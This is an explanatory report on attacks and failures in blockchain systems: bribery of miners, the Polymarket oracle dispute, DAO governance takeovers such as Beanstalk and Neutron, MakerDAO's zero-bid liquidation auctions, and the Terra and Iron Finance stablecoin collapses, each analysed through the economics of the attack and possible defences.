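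Similar bribes could work on miners. Joseph Bonneau argued in 2016 that an attacker could bribe Bitcoin miners for a short time instead of buying mining machines. Buterin had already applied the P + epsilon attack to mining. When a block earned 25 bitcoins, an attacker could promise 25.01 to anyone who mined on his branch and lost. Miners post no deposit, so the promise only has to cover the block rewards. At Budish's figure of $250,000 per block, an attacker would need about $3 million in reserve for a 12-block branch, and would spend none of it if the branch won. There are now open-source contracts that pay Ethereum validators to vote for a competing branch, or to stop validating so that the attacker's share of the stake grows.

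Bitcoin has survived nonetheless. Buterin explained this by saying that enough miners may be altruistic that an attacker can't be sure of succeeding. He added that anyone who accepts this defence of mining should also accept it for simple proof-of-stake designs.

### Polymarket and the Ukraine mineral deal

Polymarket is a betting platform where people buy shares in the outcomes of real events. A "yes" share pays a dollar if the answer is yes and nothing if it is no, so its price works as an estimate of the probability. Disputed results go to UMA, a token-based oracle. According to CoinDesk (2025), anyone can propose a result by putting up a $750 bond, and anyone can challenge it. The proposed result stands unless it is challenged, in which case holders of the UMA token vote.

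UMA's vote closely resembles SchellingCoin. According to Definalist's *outcome of the polymarket is determined by the votes of UMA voters*, people vote in secret, and the system rewards those who vote correctly and penalises those who don't. Since the vote determines what counts as correct, a voter has to consider how the others will vote. UMA also pays its voters in its own token, which should lose value if people stop trusting the oracle.

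In March 2025, Polymarket users had about $7 million at stake on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with President Trump before April. The price of "yes" jumped from 9% to 100% between 24 and 25 March, although no agreement had been reached, and the UMA vote confirmed "yes". The Block's *Polymarket probes suspected private key compromise of internal top-up wallet on Polygon* mentions an allegation that one actor with about 25% of the voting power forced the result. *Governance Attack Strikes Polymarket* says this actor held 5 million tokens in three accounts. CoinDesk identified one large voter, BornTooLate.eth, with about 1.3 million tokens.

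The large holder had only a quarter of the votes, so holders with at least another quarter must also have voted yes. They may have believed that yes was the right answer, or they may have followed the large holder to avoid a penalty. SchellingCoin's design allows this, and Buterin had warned in 2014 that a holder with 49% could announce a false answer and get the others to vote for it. Bribery seems to have played no part.

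*Governance Attack Strikes Polymarket* quotes a user who blamed negligence rather than an attack, because Polymarket clarified the question only after all the votes were in, when voters could no longer change their answers. According to CoinDesk, UMA's supporters also denied that there had been an attack. CoinDesk's *Polymarket Suffers UMA Governance Attack After Rouge Actor Becomes Top-5 Token Staker* found no large profit for anyone involved, which gives their view some support, though a failed or clumsy manipulation would also have produced none.

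Polymarket admitted that the market had been settled too soon but refused refunds, saying this was not a "market failure". Web3 is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds* reports that the wrong answer stood. The company promised clearer rules and asked users for ideas, but gave no details.

Larger disputes followed. Vasileva, in *The Polymarket community is raising awareness about an oracle attack*, describes one with over $200 million at stake, about whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had worn a suit. Such a question is especially difficult for this kind of oracle because, if honest people disagree about what counts as a suit, the truth is no longer an obvious focal point, and the known opinion of a large holder may become one instead. In April 2026, bets of more than $170 million on a ceasefire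 between the United States and Iran raised new doubts about whether such platforms can settle their markets cleanly, according to Bloomberg's *Polymarket Iran Bets Draw Fresh Dispute and Insider Scrutiny* (2026).

Definalist estimates that buying a majority of the votes from existing voters would cost about $44 million, at $2.50 per token. A buyer bringing in outside tokens would have to match all the tokens already voting, which would cost about $87 million. Both figures are far more than anyone could win on the mineral deal, but less than the sums in the later disputes. Those sums overstate the possible profit, however, because an attacker wins only on the shares he buys cheaply.

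For someone who already holds the tokens, the cost of voting dishonestly is the resulting fall in their price. A holder with 5 million tokens would lose $1.25 million if the price fell by a tenth from $2.50, which would cancel the profit from most markets. A holder with 5,000 tokens would lose only $1,250, and could not prevent the fall by voting honestly. As with miners and validators, the risk of a falling price is therefore a better defence against one large holder than against a bribe offered to thousands of small ones.

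### Borrowed votes and cheap votes

In a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, token holders vote on proposals that contain program code, and if a proposal passes, its code runs. A vote can therefore move everything the DAO controls, whereas a false answer about a mineral deal moves only the money bet on it. Fritsch, Heimbach and colleagues note that DAOs hold billions of dollars and govern many of the most popular financial protocols on blockchains.

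In April 2022 an attacker used borrowed voting power to take over Beanstalk, a stablecoin project. He took out a flash loan, in which a lending contract hands over coins on condition that the borrower returns them before the transaction ends. If the borrower fails to, the network cancels the whole transaction, including the loan. Because the lender runs no risk, it asks for no collateral, and a borrower with little money can briefly control an enormous sum. The attacker turned the borrowed coins into votes, passed a proposal that sent him the project's funds, and repaid the loan, all within one transaction. At a fee of 0.1%, votes worth $100 million would cost such an attacker $100,000. He would also lose nothing if the token's price then fell, because he would no longer hold any tokens.

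In September 2026 an attacker took over Neutron, one of the Cosmos family of connected blockchains, without needing a loan. Neutron had been in maintenance mode since June, according to White's *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack*, and its token, NTRN, was worth very little. Two applications, Astroport and Drop, still had contracts there holding a combined $9.5 million.

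Antipov (2026), in *Купить власть за $20000 и украсть миллионы. Крипторынок накрыла серия атак*, describes the takeover. The attacker submitted a proposal called "AI Agent Takeover", which looked like an experiment but contained 11 commands that could change who administered the applications' contracts. About an hour before voting closed, he uploaded code that could withdraw everything from a contract. About 11 minutes before the close, he bought 31.62 million NTRN for $20,199 and immediately staked them. After the proposal passed, he switched ten contracts to his own code and began to empty them. The active phase lasted about 24 minutes. The applications normally required a group of keyholders to approve changes jointly, but Neutron's governance had higher authority.

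The NTRN staked in governance was worth only about $113,000 in total, and the attacker's purchase cost less than a fifth of that. He could only have won because most of the other holders didn't vote against him. They had little time to react to his last-minute purchase, especially since Neutron was expediting the proposal, as Whale Alert's *Cosmos Hub resumes after 24-hour outage following attacker stake* (2026) reports.

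He got away with only part of the money. Toon (2026), in *Cosmos hub halts for 24 hours after Neutron governance attack*, reports that a halt of Neutron trapped about $5 million. Validators of the Cosmos Hub, a neighbouring network, then stopped their own chain for more than a day, which secured another 1.2 million of the Hub's coins, worth over $2.2 million. (White gives the number of coins recovered as 1.73 million.) The attacker kept about $1.8 million that he had already moved to Ethereum. The two halts prevented most of the theft, but the second made everyone on the Cosmos Hub wait because of a vote on another network.

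Neutron was one of several such takeovers in 2026. Blockaid's *Governance takeovers* describes three others. An attacker spent about $4.4 million on votes in BonkDAO and took roughly $20 million. At BarnBridge, an attacker used a voting position worth $600 to take about $777,000 from some 50 wallets whose owners had, years earlier, given the project's contracts permission to move their tokens. The third target was Token of Power, whose rules, as AMBCrypto explains, let someone create a proposal, vote on it and carry it out in a single transaction. The attacker used a majority to create 10 billion new tokens, which he exchanged for 944.2 ETH, worth about $1.58 million, according to The Defiant's *Attacker Mints 10 Billion TOP Tokens Through Governance Takeover*. He had started with 662 ETH, so even if he spent all of it on votes, he made over 280 ETH.

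| Project | Cost of the votes | Money taken | Taken per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token of Power | At most $1.1 million | $1.58 million | At least $1.40 |
| BonkDAO | $4.4 million | $20 million | $4.50 |
| Neutron | $20,199 | $9.5 million, of which he kept $1.8 million | $470, of which he kept $90 |
| BarnBridge | $600 | $777,000 | $1,300 |

### The price of a deciding vote

Borrowed votes and cheap votes succeed for the same reason. Suppose an attacker needs n tokens to decide a vote and pays an average price of p for each. After the attack he sells them and recovers a fraction ρ of what he paid. The vote gives him control over assets worth V, and he manages to carry off a fraction e of them. The attack loses money if

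(1 − ρ)np > eV.

A flash loan brings ρ close to 1 because the attacker returns the tokens at full value, so the left side shrinks to the loan fee. On Neutron, the left side was very small because p was very small. Even if the tokens became worthless afterwards and the attacker kept only 19% of the assets, he gained about 90 times what he spent.

If the attacker cannot resell any tokens and can take everything the vote controls, the condition becomes np > V, meaning that enough tokens to decide the vote must cost more than the total value it controls. This is a useful first test, but a protocol can pass it and still be unsafe if the tokens can be resold. Suppose a majority costs $10 million and controls $5 million. An attacker who can resell his tokens for 60% of what he paid loses $4 million on them, takes the $5 million, and makes a profit of $1 million. With bribes, the left side of the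 condition becomes the total the attacker expects to pay, which can be zero in the P + epsilon attack.

Buying tokens raises their price, which makes an attack slightly more expensive. In March 2026 an attacker bought 40 million tokens of the lending project Moonwell to submit a proposal that would have given him full control. The tokens would have cost $1,000 at the earlier price, and he still paid only about $1,800, according to BingX's *Attacker Spends $1,808 to Table Moonwell Governance Proposal Seeking Full Control*.

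The number of votes needed depends on turnout, and a minimum turnout, or quorum, is hard to set well. Abracadabra, a project that once held more than $6 billion, needed two attempts to pass a proposal to close itself down. Harrison (2026) reports in *Abracadabra breaks its DAO to shut down protocol* that the project succeeded only after cutting its quorum from 3 billion tokens to 300 million, which were worth about $26,000. The old quorum had stopped the remaining holders from closing the project, but an outsider could meet the new one cheaply.

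Projects in decline are the most exposed, because the token's price and voter turnout usually fall long before the last users withdraw their money. A design that met the condition at launch can fail it a few years later even if its code hasn't changed. Neodyme, a security company, describes an earlier example in which an attacker used a mispriced token to take over Synthetify's inactive DAO in October 2023.

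If each person had one vote, buying more tokens would not bring more votes, but a blockchain cannot tell people apart. Nathan Schneider, quoted in P2P Foundation's *Limitations of Cryptoeconomic Governance Mechanisms*, sees this as the reason votes attach to tokens. He notes that companies also give more votes to people with more shares, but laws limit what the largest shareholders can do. Quadratic voting is a compromise in which voting power grows with the square root of the tokens a person commits. A holder of a million tokens gets 1,000 votes instead of a million. But if he divides the tokens equally among 100 accounts, each account gets 100 votes, giving him 10,000 in total. Schneider therefore warns that quadratic voting weakens large buyers only if the system can reliably identify people.

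### Delays, vetoes and locks

A delay between acquiring tokens and voting with them prevents flash-loan attacks, because the borrower has to repay the loan within the same transaction. Many systems impose this delay by counting only tokens held when the proposal opened. On Neutron, this rule would have excluded the tokens bought 11 minutes before voting closed. The attacker could still have bought them a week earlier for a similar price, but other holders would have had more time to notice.

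A second delay, between the passing of a proposal and its execution, gives people time to withdraw their money or stop the proposal. BonkDAO had neither this delay nor any second check, according to Hypernative (2026), which sells monitoring software. Hypernative contrasts this with an attempt on hyUSD, a token that was built on the Reserve protocol and had been dormant for more than a year. Someone proposed replacing two of hyUSD's main contracts with unverified code, which would have let the proposer take about $80,000 and all the tokens that other people had staked on hyUSD. The team behind Reserve was watching for such proposals and had time to stop this one.

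A delay helps only if somebody uses it to read the code. In May 2023 an attacker took over the DAO of Tornado Cash, a service that hides where coins come from, by copying an old proposal and adding a hidden way to replace its code later. His description claimed that the logic was identical to the old proposal's. The Synthetify attacker first submitted spam proposals to see whether anybody was paying attention. Neodyme concludes that defenders should concentrate on deception of this kind. Delays also slow down urgent repairs as much as attacks.

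Someone must also have the power to act on what they find. A project can give a small committee a veto over proposals that have passed. This brings back trusted people, whom token voting was supposed to make unnecessary, and an attacker can bribe or threaten them. But a committee that can only block proposals cannot steal the funds itself, so at worst it can paralyse the project. For most treasuries, that risk is worth taking. Neutron had no effective veto of this kind, and the validators who halted two blockchains provided a much cruder one.

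Locking tokens for a period after a vote affects ρ, because the attacker has to hold them while the news spreads and the price falls, and others may be able to seize them. In September 2025, an attacker who was draining $4.1 million from Shibarium, a network connected to the Shiba Inu coin, temporarily staked millions of dollars' worth of its governance token, BONE, to gain control over validation. BONE has since lost more than 43% of its value, according to The Block's *Shiba Inu's Shibarium preps bridge restart and plans user refunds*. Shiba Inu's *Shibarium update* describes how the developers recovered the 4.6 million BONE the attacker had staked. The developers also gave themselves the power to freeze the stake of any address they flag as malicious, which may worry honest stakers.

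Locks would not have protected Neutron, because the attacker could afford to lose his entire $20,199. When votes are that cheap, only V is left to change. Blockaid criticises projects for connecting votes directly to their most dangerous powers. A DAO could instead cap what any one proposal can spend, or keep votes from replacing the contracts that hold users' money. A project that is winding down could give up such powers before its token loses its value. These limits make the organisation less flexible, but unlike a higher quorum, they don't depend on turnout.

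### Appeal by forking

For votes on facts, capping the stakes would defeat much of the purpose, and delays don't help if the majority is corrupt. Buterin argues in *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff* (2015) that many such systems resist attackers only up to a certain size. Once an attacker is large enough to succeed, the attack costs nothing and the other participants gain by going along with it. The remaining option is to let people outside the vote reject its result.

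*Get the facts, hard-fork all the things* describes a token that is easy to fork. A contract of about 100 lines keeps separate balances for every version of reality that anyone supports. If voters declare that a deal took place and others disagree, the token splits into two branches, one for each answer. Users can then follow the branch they believe, or the one with the more valuable token. A briber can win the vote on his own branch but can't make anyone want its tokens. The honest branch could also cancel the tokens of everyone who voted for the false answer, much as social slashing would remove an attacker's stake from Ethereum.

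Splitting the token usually doesn't split the money that depends on it. Polymarket's bettors stake a dollar-linked coin, and the $7 million from the mineral market could not be paid to both sides. Polymarket's contract would have to choose a branch, which would mean settling the original question again. If it followed the branch whose token had the higher price, an attacker would have to prop up the price of his own branch until the bets paid out. That might be expensive, but he could weigh the expense against the gain. A split also needs users to pay attention and broadly agree about what happened. They probably could agree that a treaty was unsigned, but an argument over whether a jacket counts as part of a suit would leave honest people on both branches.

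## MakerDAO's liquidation auctions in March 2020

MakerDAO is a lending system on Ethereum that issues DAI, a stablecoin designed to hold a price of one dollar. Holders of its governance token, MKR, vote on its rules. People create DAI by borrowing it against ether worth considerably more than the loan. If the price of ether falls too far, a smart contract auctions their collateral to outside bidders. On 12 March 2020, known as Black Thursday, bidders won more than a third of that day's auctions by offering almost nothing.

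### A loan and its liquidation

A borrower deposits ether in a smart contract called a vault and receives newly created DAI, which she can spend or use to buy more ether. She gets her deposit back by repaying the DAI with interest. Nobody can pursue an anonymous borrower for an unpaid debt, so the collateral must always cover the loan. MakerDAO required ether worth at least 150% of the debt. Ether would still have value if DAI failed, unlike the backing of some algorithmic stablecoins.

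Suppose a borrower deposits 50 ETH at $194 each, the price just before the crash, and borrows 5,000 DAI. The collateral is worth $9,700, or 194% of the debt, and it reaches the 150% minimum when ether falls to $150. At $140 the collateral is worth $7,000, and anyone can trigger a liquidation. The contract takes the ether and adds a 13% penalty to the debt, so the auction has to raise 5,650 DAI.

The bidders, whom MakerDAO calls keepers, run automated programs. Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Study of DeFi Liquidations*, describe an auction with two phases:

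1. Bidders offer rising amounts of DAI for all 50 ETH until someone offers the full 5,650.
2. The payment then stays at 5,650 DAI, and bidders compete by accepting less and less of the ether. The borrower gets the rest back.

If the winner accepts 41.5 ETH, worth $5,810, she makes $160 before costs. The borrower gets back 8.5 ETH, worth $1,190, and keeps the 5,000 DAI she borrowed, so the liquidation costs her $810. Competition normally kept the bidders' discount small. *Quantitative analysis of makerDAOs liquidation system* (Kjaeer, 2021) found that the median auction outside the two days of the crash raised 97.4% of the ether's market value.

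### Black Thursday

Ether fell from $194 to $111 in a day, according to Glassnode's *What Really Happened To MakerDAO?* As people rushed to sell coins or save their loans from liquidation, the average transaction fee rose more than sixfold to almost 80 gwei per unit of gas. It reached about 200 gwei in some hours and passed 400 the next day. Ethereum still sold block space by first-price auction, so transactions offering the usual fee got stuck.

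The congestion also delayed MakerDAO's price oracle, which at one point reported $166 when the market price was about $130. The delay gave some borrowers time to add collateral. But when the update arrived, the reported price dropped by more than 20% at once. Services that topped up vaults automatically could not help, because the drop took collateral ratios straight from above their trigger to below the 150% limit.

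About 1,200 vaults went into liquidation. MakerDAO's *The Market Collapse of March 12-13, 2020* (2020) counts roughly four active keepers. The keeper belonging to the Maker Foundation, which had developed the protocol, could not place bids for several hours. Kjaeer notes that its software had no proper strategy for setting fees. Another keeper ran out of DAI and took hours to find more, because the exchanges that sold it were congested too. The remaining two began bidding zero. CoinDesk's *For DeFi's Sake, Maker Should Take Blame for Black Thursday Losses* adds that some bidders stayed away because the price was falling so fast. A bidder who bought ether for 170 DAI might have to sell it for 130 two hours later.

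An auction ended ten minutes after the latest bid, so a zero bid won if nobody outbid it in that time. *The history and slow death of Dai* (Tomlin, 2026) traces the bidder who made the first zero bid, at 12:49 UTC. By 17:04 this bidder had collected 30,296 ETH from 607 auctions, worth about $3.3 million at the day's closing price. From the first zero bid onward, the bidder placed 965 bids of less than a millionth of a DAI each. The bidder also won four lots, holding 200 ETH, but never collected them. In October 2026 an attacker exploited a flaw in the bidder's old contract and took that ether, by then worth about $543,000.

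### Counting the damage

An auction that reaches the second phase has raised enough to cover the debt and the penalty. Kjaeer used this to measure how well the ether auctions worked:

| Period | Auctions | Share that covered the debt |
|---|---|---|
| 18 November 2019 to 11 March 2020 | 626 | 96.8% |
| 12 and 13 March | 4,094 | 29.6% |
| 14 to 16 March | 102 | 61.8% |
| 17 March to 17 November 2020 | 356 | 100% |

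CoinDesk cites a count by the research team Whiterabbit, in which 1,462 of 3,994 liquidations (36.6%) gave the bidder a 100% discount. The two counts cover slightly different sets of auctions, but together they suggest that about another third of the auctions raised some money and still fell short.

In the example, a bidder who pays nothing gets ether worth $7,000. The borrower loses the $1,190 she should have got back, and 5,000 DAI remain in circulation with no collateral behind them. Across the system, MakerDAO counted a shortfall of more than 5.4 million DAI. The Block's *MakerDAO won't compensate Vaults affected by liquidations during the March market crash* (2020) quotes an estimate that borrowers received up to $2.5 million less ether than they would have from working auctions. Together, the two losses come to about $7.9 million, close to Whiterabbit's figure of $8.325 million for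 the losses from zero bids.

Qin and colleagues estimate that bidders in MakerDAO's auctions made $13.13 million in profit over the whole of March. This figure includes lots won cheaply as well as those won for nothing, and it values the ether at the oracle's price, which lagged behind the falling market.

### Why a bidder without rivals offers nothing

The auction had no minimum price and relied on rivals to push the bids up. Let v be the value of the lot, b the bid, f the transaction fee and q the probability that a rival answers in time. If the bidder gives up once somebody outbids her, her expected profit is

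(1 − q)(v − b) − f.

When no rival can act, q is zero and raising her bid only reduces her profit, so she should offer the smallest amount the contract accepts. This can make sense even if she isn't certain she is alone, because if someone outbids her, she gets her DAI back and loses only the fee. With a lot worth $7,000 and a fee of $5, a 1% chance that nobody outbids her makes a zero bid worth $65 on average. Once that chance exceeds about 2.3%, bidding zero beats a guaranteed ordinary profit of $160.

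The designers assumed that several bidders could act at once during a crash. But the bidders all depended on the same congested network and all needed DAI, which borrowers were also buying to repay their loans. At one point its price reached $1.126. Kjaeer's figures imply that the average auction had to recover about 4,400 DAI of debt, or 5,000 with the penalty. A bidder with 100,000 DAI could therefore cover only about 20 lots at a time, while almost 800 auctions ended in the busiest hour. Someone bidding zero needed no DAI and could bid on all of them.

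Few bidders competed even in calmer times. Qin and colleagues counted an average of 1.99 per auction in data running to April 2021. Kjaeer suggests that high auction prices, though good for borrowers, may have discouraged new bidders. Bidders had to cover software, fees and capital from a 2.6% discount, which left them little reason to keep large reserves of DAI ready for a rare crash.

Some bidders may also have helped to disable their rivals. Kjaeer describes an analysis that found accounts flooding the network with useless transactions, which some accounts replaced more than 20 times a minute. The fees were too low for miners to include the transactions soon, but high enough to keep them in the queue. This overloaded some computers and distorted the output of the tools that other bidders used to choose their fees. Three weeks after the crash, MakerDAO said there was not enough evidence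 to confirm or rule out an attack. If the analysis is right, the zero bidders had partial control over q and spent little to lower it.

### Longer auctions and new tokens

MKR holders began changing the rules the next day. They extended the time for answering a bid from ten minutes to six hours and raised the maximum lot from 50 to 500 ETH, so that bidders needed fewer transactions. They also accepted USDC, a dollar-backed coin, as collateral, which gave people another way to create DAI when it was scarce.

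A longer auction gives rivals more time to get their bids through a congested network, but it also locks up the leading bidder's DAI for up to six hours while the price of ether moves. Qin and colleagues found 641 MakerDAO liquidations in which the bidder lost money because of these price changes. An update in August 2020 limited the demand on bidders by capping the total to be raised across all active auctions, initially at 20 million DAI.

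All 356 ether auctions in the eight months from 17 March covered their debts, but they were a mild test of the system. When ether fell by about 30% over four days in September, borrowers rescued most of the threatened loans, and only 760,000 DAI of debt went into liquidation, compared with 18 million over the two days in March.

To cover the shortfall, the protocol created 20,980 new MKR and sold them for 5.3 million DAI, or about 253 DAI each. MKR holders vote on the protocol's rules, and new tokens dilute their holdings, so they lose value when those rules leave DAI without full backing. The sale restored the backing, but in September 2020 MakerDAO decided not to compensate the borrowers who had lost their collateral. Dilution therefore gives MKR holders no incentive to prevent losses that fall only on borrowers. If a lone bidder had paid 5,650 DAI for all 50 ETH in the example, the borrower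 would have lost $1,190 and the MKR holders nothing.

### Auctions with a falling price

MKR holders approved a full redesign of the auctions in March 2021. In the new auctions, described in MakerDAO's *MIP45* (2021), the price starts above the oracle's price, for instance by 20%, and falls until someone accepts it. The buyer can take all or part of the ether, and the sale is final immediately.

The proposal gives an example in which the oracle price is 200 DAI and a vault's 347.32 ETH is auctioned to raise 60,000 DAI. The auction price starts at 240 DAI and would reach zero after six hours. Alice buys 256.41 ETH at 195 DAI each, a little over an hour into the auction. Bob buys the other 90.91 ETH at 110 DAI each, about two hours later.

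Because the sale settles instantly, a buyer needs no DAI of her own. In a single transaction, she can take the ether, sell it on a decentralised exchange and pay the auction from the proceeds, as with a flash loan. Anyone who can pay the transaction fee can now compete, so a shortage of DAI among a few specialists matters far less.

A bidder without rivals can still gain by waiting, as Bob did. MakerDAO limits this gain by halting an auction when the price falls below a set fraction of its starting level. Someone then has to restart it from the latest oracle price, and the contract can pay a reward for doing so. MakerDAO's example uses a fraction of 60%, which would have stopped the price at 144 DAI, before Bob bought. In the earlier example with ether at $140, the price would start at $168 and stop at about $101. A lone bidder who waited until the last moment would pay about 5,040 DAI for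 the 50 ETH, enough to cover the loan but not the whole penalty. This limit works without rival bidders, but it doesn't guarantee a buyer, and in a crash the oracle price is at least an hour out of date.

The proposal also lists new risks. If the price drops faster than a congested network can process purchases, buyers may pay much less than they were willing to. Purchases that need no capital are easy for trading bots to copy. If there is a reward for starting liquidations, a borrower could split her loan among many small vaults and liquidate them herself to collect it.

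### Later crashes

Far more collateral was at stake under the redesigned system. Qin and colleagues calculated that another 43% fall in the price of ether at the end of April 2021 would have exposed up to $1.07 billion of MakerDAO's collateral to liquidation.

On 10 October 2025 ether fell by about 20% within half an hour, and traders across the crypto markets suffered about $19 billion of liquidations, according to Halm (2025), in *Flash Crash Liquidations and Market Resilience*. Two other lending systems were left with little bad debt, meaning debt that the collateral did not cover. Chaos Labs (2025), a risk-management company, found about $500,000 of it at Aave, which sells collateral immediately at a preset discount. It blamed thinly traded coins and delayed price updates, and warned that the delays could have caused larger losses if prices had kept falling. Aave's income from liquidations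 still exceeded its bad debt by an estimated $1.5 million. Chaos Labs' *Market Volatility Risk Update* (2025) reports $1.38 million of bad debt at Venus, which also made a net gain.

These results suggest that lenders can now liquidate collateral quickly in a crash, but they are only indirect evidence about MakerDAO's auctions. Ether also fell only about half as far as in March 2020. MakerDAO renamed itself Sky in 2024, and Tomlin reports that in November 2026 it ended new borrowing from the older ether vaults, where repayments already exceeded new loans.

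## Algorithmic stablecoins: Iron Finance and Terra

Unlike MakerDAO's DAI, an algorithmic stablecoin tries to hold a fixed price through trading incentives instead of full outside reserves. The largest was TerraUSD (UST), the Terra blockchain's dollar coin. It was backed by LUNA, Terra's own coin, whose value depended heavily on the success of UST. Such backing is called endogenous collateral. In May 2022 both coins collapsed within days, erasing about $50 billion of market value. A smaller coin, IRON, had failed in a similar way 11 months earlier.

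### A dollar's worth of LUNA

Do Kwon and Daniel Shin founded Terraform Labs, the company behind Terra, in 2018. A smart contract on Terra exchanged one UST for $1 worth of newly created LUNA, or $1 worth of LUNA for one new UST, and destroyed the coins it received. Traders could therefore profit whenever UST strayed from a dollar:

- If UST cost $0.98, a trader could buy 1,000 UST for $980, swap them for $1,000 worth of LUNA and sell it, making $20. This reduced the supply of UST and pushed its price up.
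- If UST cost $1.02, she could buy $1,000 worth of LUNA, swap it for 1,000 UST and sell them for $1,020. This increased the supply and pushed the price down.

The contract took the price of LUNA from an oracle that collected it from exchanges every 30 seconds. *Anatomy of a Run* (Liu, Makarov and Schoar, 2023) explains how a trader could have abused this. She could sell LUNA to depress its price, swap UST for a large amount of LUNA, push the price back up and swap the LUNA for more UST than she started with. To prevent this, Terra charged a fee that rose once swaps passed a daily limit. The limit started at $400,000 and reached $293 million by February 2022.

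The scheme worked only if people wanted LUNA. Holders could earn a share of Terra's transaction fees and vote on its rules, but Liu and colleagues conclude that most of the demand was speculative.

### How conversion dilutes LUNA

Let V be the total value of the system, S the number of LUNA outstanding and U the dollar amount of UST that holders convert. If LUNA costs p, the contract creates U/p new coins. All the LUNA together must then be worth V:

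p(S + U/p) = V, so p = (V − U)/S.

With V fixed at $10 billion and S at 100 million, the price falls as follows:

| UST converted | Price of LUNA | New LUNA created | Share of all LUNA going to former UST holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 | None | 0% |
| $5 billion | $50 | 100 million | 50% |
| $9 billion | $10 | 900 million | 90% |
| $9.9 billion | $1 | 9.9 billion | 99% |
| $10 billion | $0 | No number is enough | n/a |

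Conversion does not have to cause a crash. Liu and colleagues compare UST to warrants, which let investors obtain newly issued shares in a company. Suppose the system is worth V, with U dollars of UST and S LUNA outstanding. If traders understand that UST is a claim on that value, LUNA already costs (V − U)/S before anyone converts, and a swap doesn't change its price. The more serious danger is a fall in V. With $5 billion of UST outstanding, a fall in V from $10 billion to $6 billion takes LUNA from $50 to $10, so a 40% loss for the system is an 80% loss for LUNA holders. If V falls below $5 billion, the contract can no longer redeem every UST for a dollar's worth of LUNA.

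V also depends on the UST holders themselves, because Terra has few uses without its stablecoin. Suppose V would be only $4 billion if all of them left. One holder then faces these payoffs for each UST:

| | The others stay | The others leave |
|---|---|---|
| She stays | $1 plus interest | Nothing |
| She leaves | $1 | About $0.80 on average |

A stablecoin holder does best to stay if the others stay and to leave if they leave, so everyone staying and everyone leaving are both equilibria. In a run, those who leave first get close to a dollar and the last get nothing, so a holder who only suspects that others are about to leave has a reason to go before them. Bank depositors face the same problem, but deposit insurance and central banks give them reasons to stay that Terra's users lacked.

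### Warnings and models

Critics had described the weakness before Terra collapsed. *Algorithmic Stablecoins are doomed to fail* (Byrne, 2017) ridiculed the idea that game theory could peg a coin to a real asset if holders had no enforceable right to exchange the coin for that asset. *Built to Fail* (Clements, 2021) argued that such coins need a minimum level of demand, independent traders willing to do the arbitrage, and reliable price information, none of which a designer can guarantee.

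d'Avernas, Maurin and Vandeweyer (2022), in *Can Stablecoins be Stable?*, worked out how much a peg can withstand. In their model, people find a stablecoin useful only while it holds its peg. When demand falls, the issuer buys coins back, and raises the money by selling new shares, which correspond to LUNA. They proved that a coin without outside collateral always has an equilibrium in which it is worth nothing, even if smart contracts fix all the issuer's policies in advance. A worthless coin is no use for payments, and interest paid in that coin is worthless too, so nobody has a reason to buy it.

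There is also an equilibrium in which the peg survives small shocks. Let φ be the fraction of each coin that outside reserves cover, and e the value of the issuer's shares per dollar of stablecoins in normal times. If demand falls by a fraction d, the issuer has to buy back that fraction of the coins. Each costs it 1 − φ after it releases the reserves, and the most it can raise is the remaining value of its shares, which shrinks along with demand. The peg therefore holds if

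(1 − φ)d ≤ e(1 − d), which means d ≤ e/(e + 1 − φ).

If the shares are worth half as much as the stablecoins and there are no reserves, the peg survives a fall in demand of up to a third. If reserves cover half of each coin and the shares are still worth half as much as the stablecoins, it survives a fall of up to a half. After a larger shock, the shares are worth nothing and the peg breaks, though the stablecoin may keep some value because people hope for a recovery.

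Money held in reserve could earn more elsewhere, so in the model the issuer often profits most by holding less than full reserves. It may also be unwilling to buy coins back even when it can afford to, because its shareholders pay for the purchase while much of the benefit goes to the coin's holders. In the version published in May 2026, d'Avernas and colleagues conclude that promises to buy coins back are not credible even with full collateral, unless the issuer gives up control. The issuer can give up control through smart contracts that cannot be changed, or by letting users create and redeem the coins themselves, as DAI does.

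Terra's collapse took several days, which is harder to explain. If traders could see that a run would destroy LUNA, its price should have dropped to almost nothing at once. *A Luna-tic Stablecoin Crash* (Uhlig, 2022) explains the slower fall by assuming that the run could have stopped at any moment. Suppose LUNA costs $50, and there is a 5% chance that in the next hour the panic will end and the price will return to $100. A trader who holds it breaks even on average if the price otherwise falls to $47.37. The price therefore keeps falling every hour that the panic continues.

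In the simplest case of Uhlig's model, LUNA has already fallen to about (1 − α) times its normal price when conversions begin, where α is the total amount of UST that traders expect holders to convert, divided by LUNA's normal market value. If traders expect $15 billion of conversions and LUNA's normal market value is $30 billion, the price halves. This is the same as the dilution formula, but with expected conversions instead of actual ones. The real price also fell by roughly half before most of the conversions took place.

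UST holders in the model leave once the probability of collapse, P, is high enough. If keeping a coin is worth 1 + φ when the peg survives and ν when it fails (φ now stands for the benefit of holding the coin), a holder should convert when

P ≥ φ/(1 + φ − ν).

If the benefit is 5 cents and the coin is worth 20 cents after a collapse, the threshold is about 6%. Uhlig infers that most holders waited until the probability of collapse was much higher, and about 60% of UST was still in circulation when conversion stopped. But he chose the model's hidden probabilities to fit the price data, so the results are an interpretation of the crash and do not test the theory.

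### Iron Finance

The first large run on this kind of design hit a coin with substantial reserves. Iron Finance issued IRON on the Polygon blockchain and backed each coin with about 75 cents in USDC, the dollar-backed coin, and 25 cents in its own token, TITAN. Users could create an IRON by handing over this mixture and get it back by redeeming the coin.

*Runs on Algorithmic Stablecoins* (Adams and Ibert, 2022) reconstructs the failure from transaction records. TITAN's price had risen by more than 600% in a week, apparently helped by a blog post from the investor Mark Cuban. On 16 June 2021, a few very large sales started a collapse, and the price fell from $60 to nearly zero within hours.

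Iron's contract valued TITAN at its average price over the previous ten minutes, which was far above the market price during the collapse. Suppose the average was still $50 when the market price had fallen to $25. Creating one IRON took 75 cents in USDC and 0.005 TITAN, which cost only 12.5 cents. Traders could create IRON for 87.5 cents and sell it for up to a dollar, which pushed IRON's price down. Redeeming an IRON also brought in only 87.5 cents, so the arbitrage that was supposed to support the peg no longer did. Using the current price would have removed the delay but made manipulation easier.

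The contract could also raise the share of USDC in IRON's backing when the coin fell below a dollar, but only by 0.25 percentage points an hour, so going from 75% to full backing would have taken 100 hours. Iron Finance bought TITAN with spare reserves, which raised the price only briefly. It then suspended redemptions and later reopened them at 0.74 USDC per IRON, according to The Defiant's *Iron Finance implodes after bank run*. The largest accounts sold almost everything during the run, while the smaller ones bought more than they sold.

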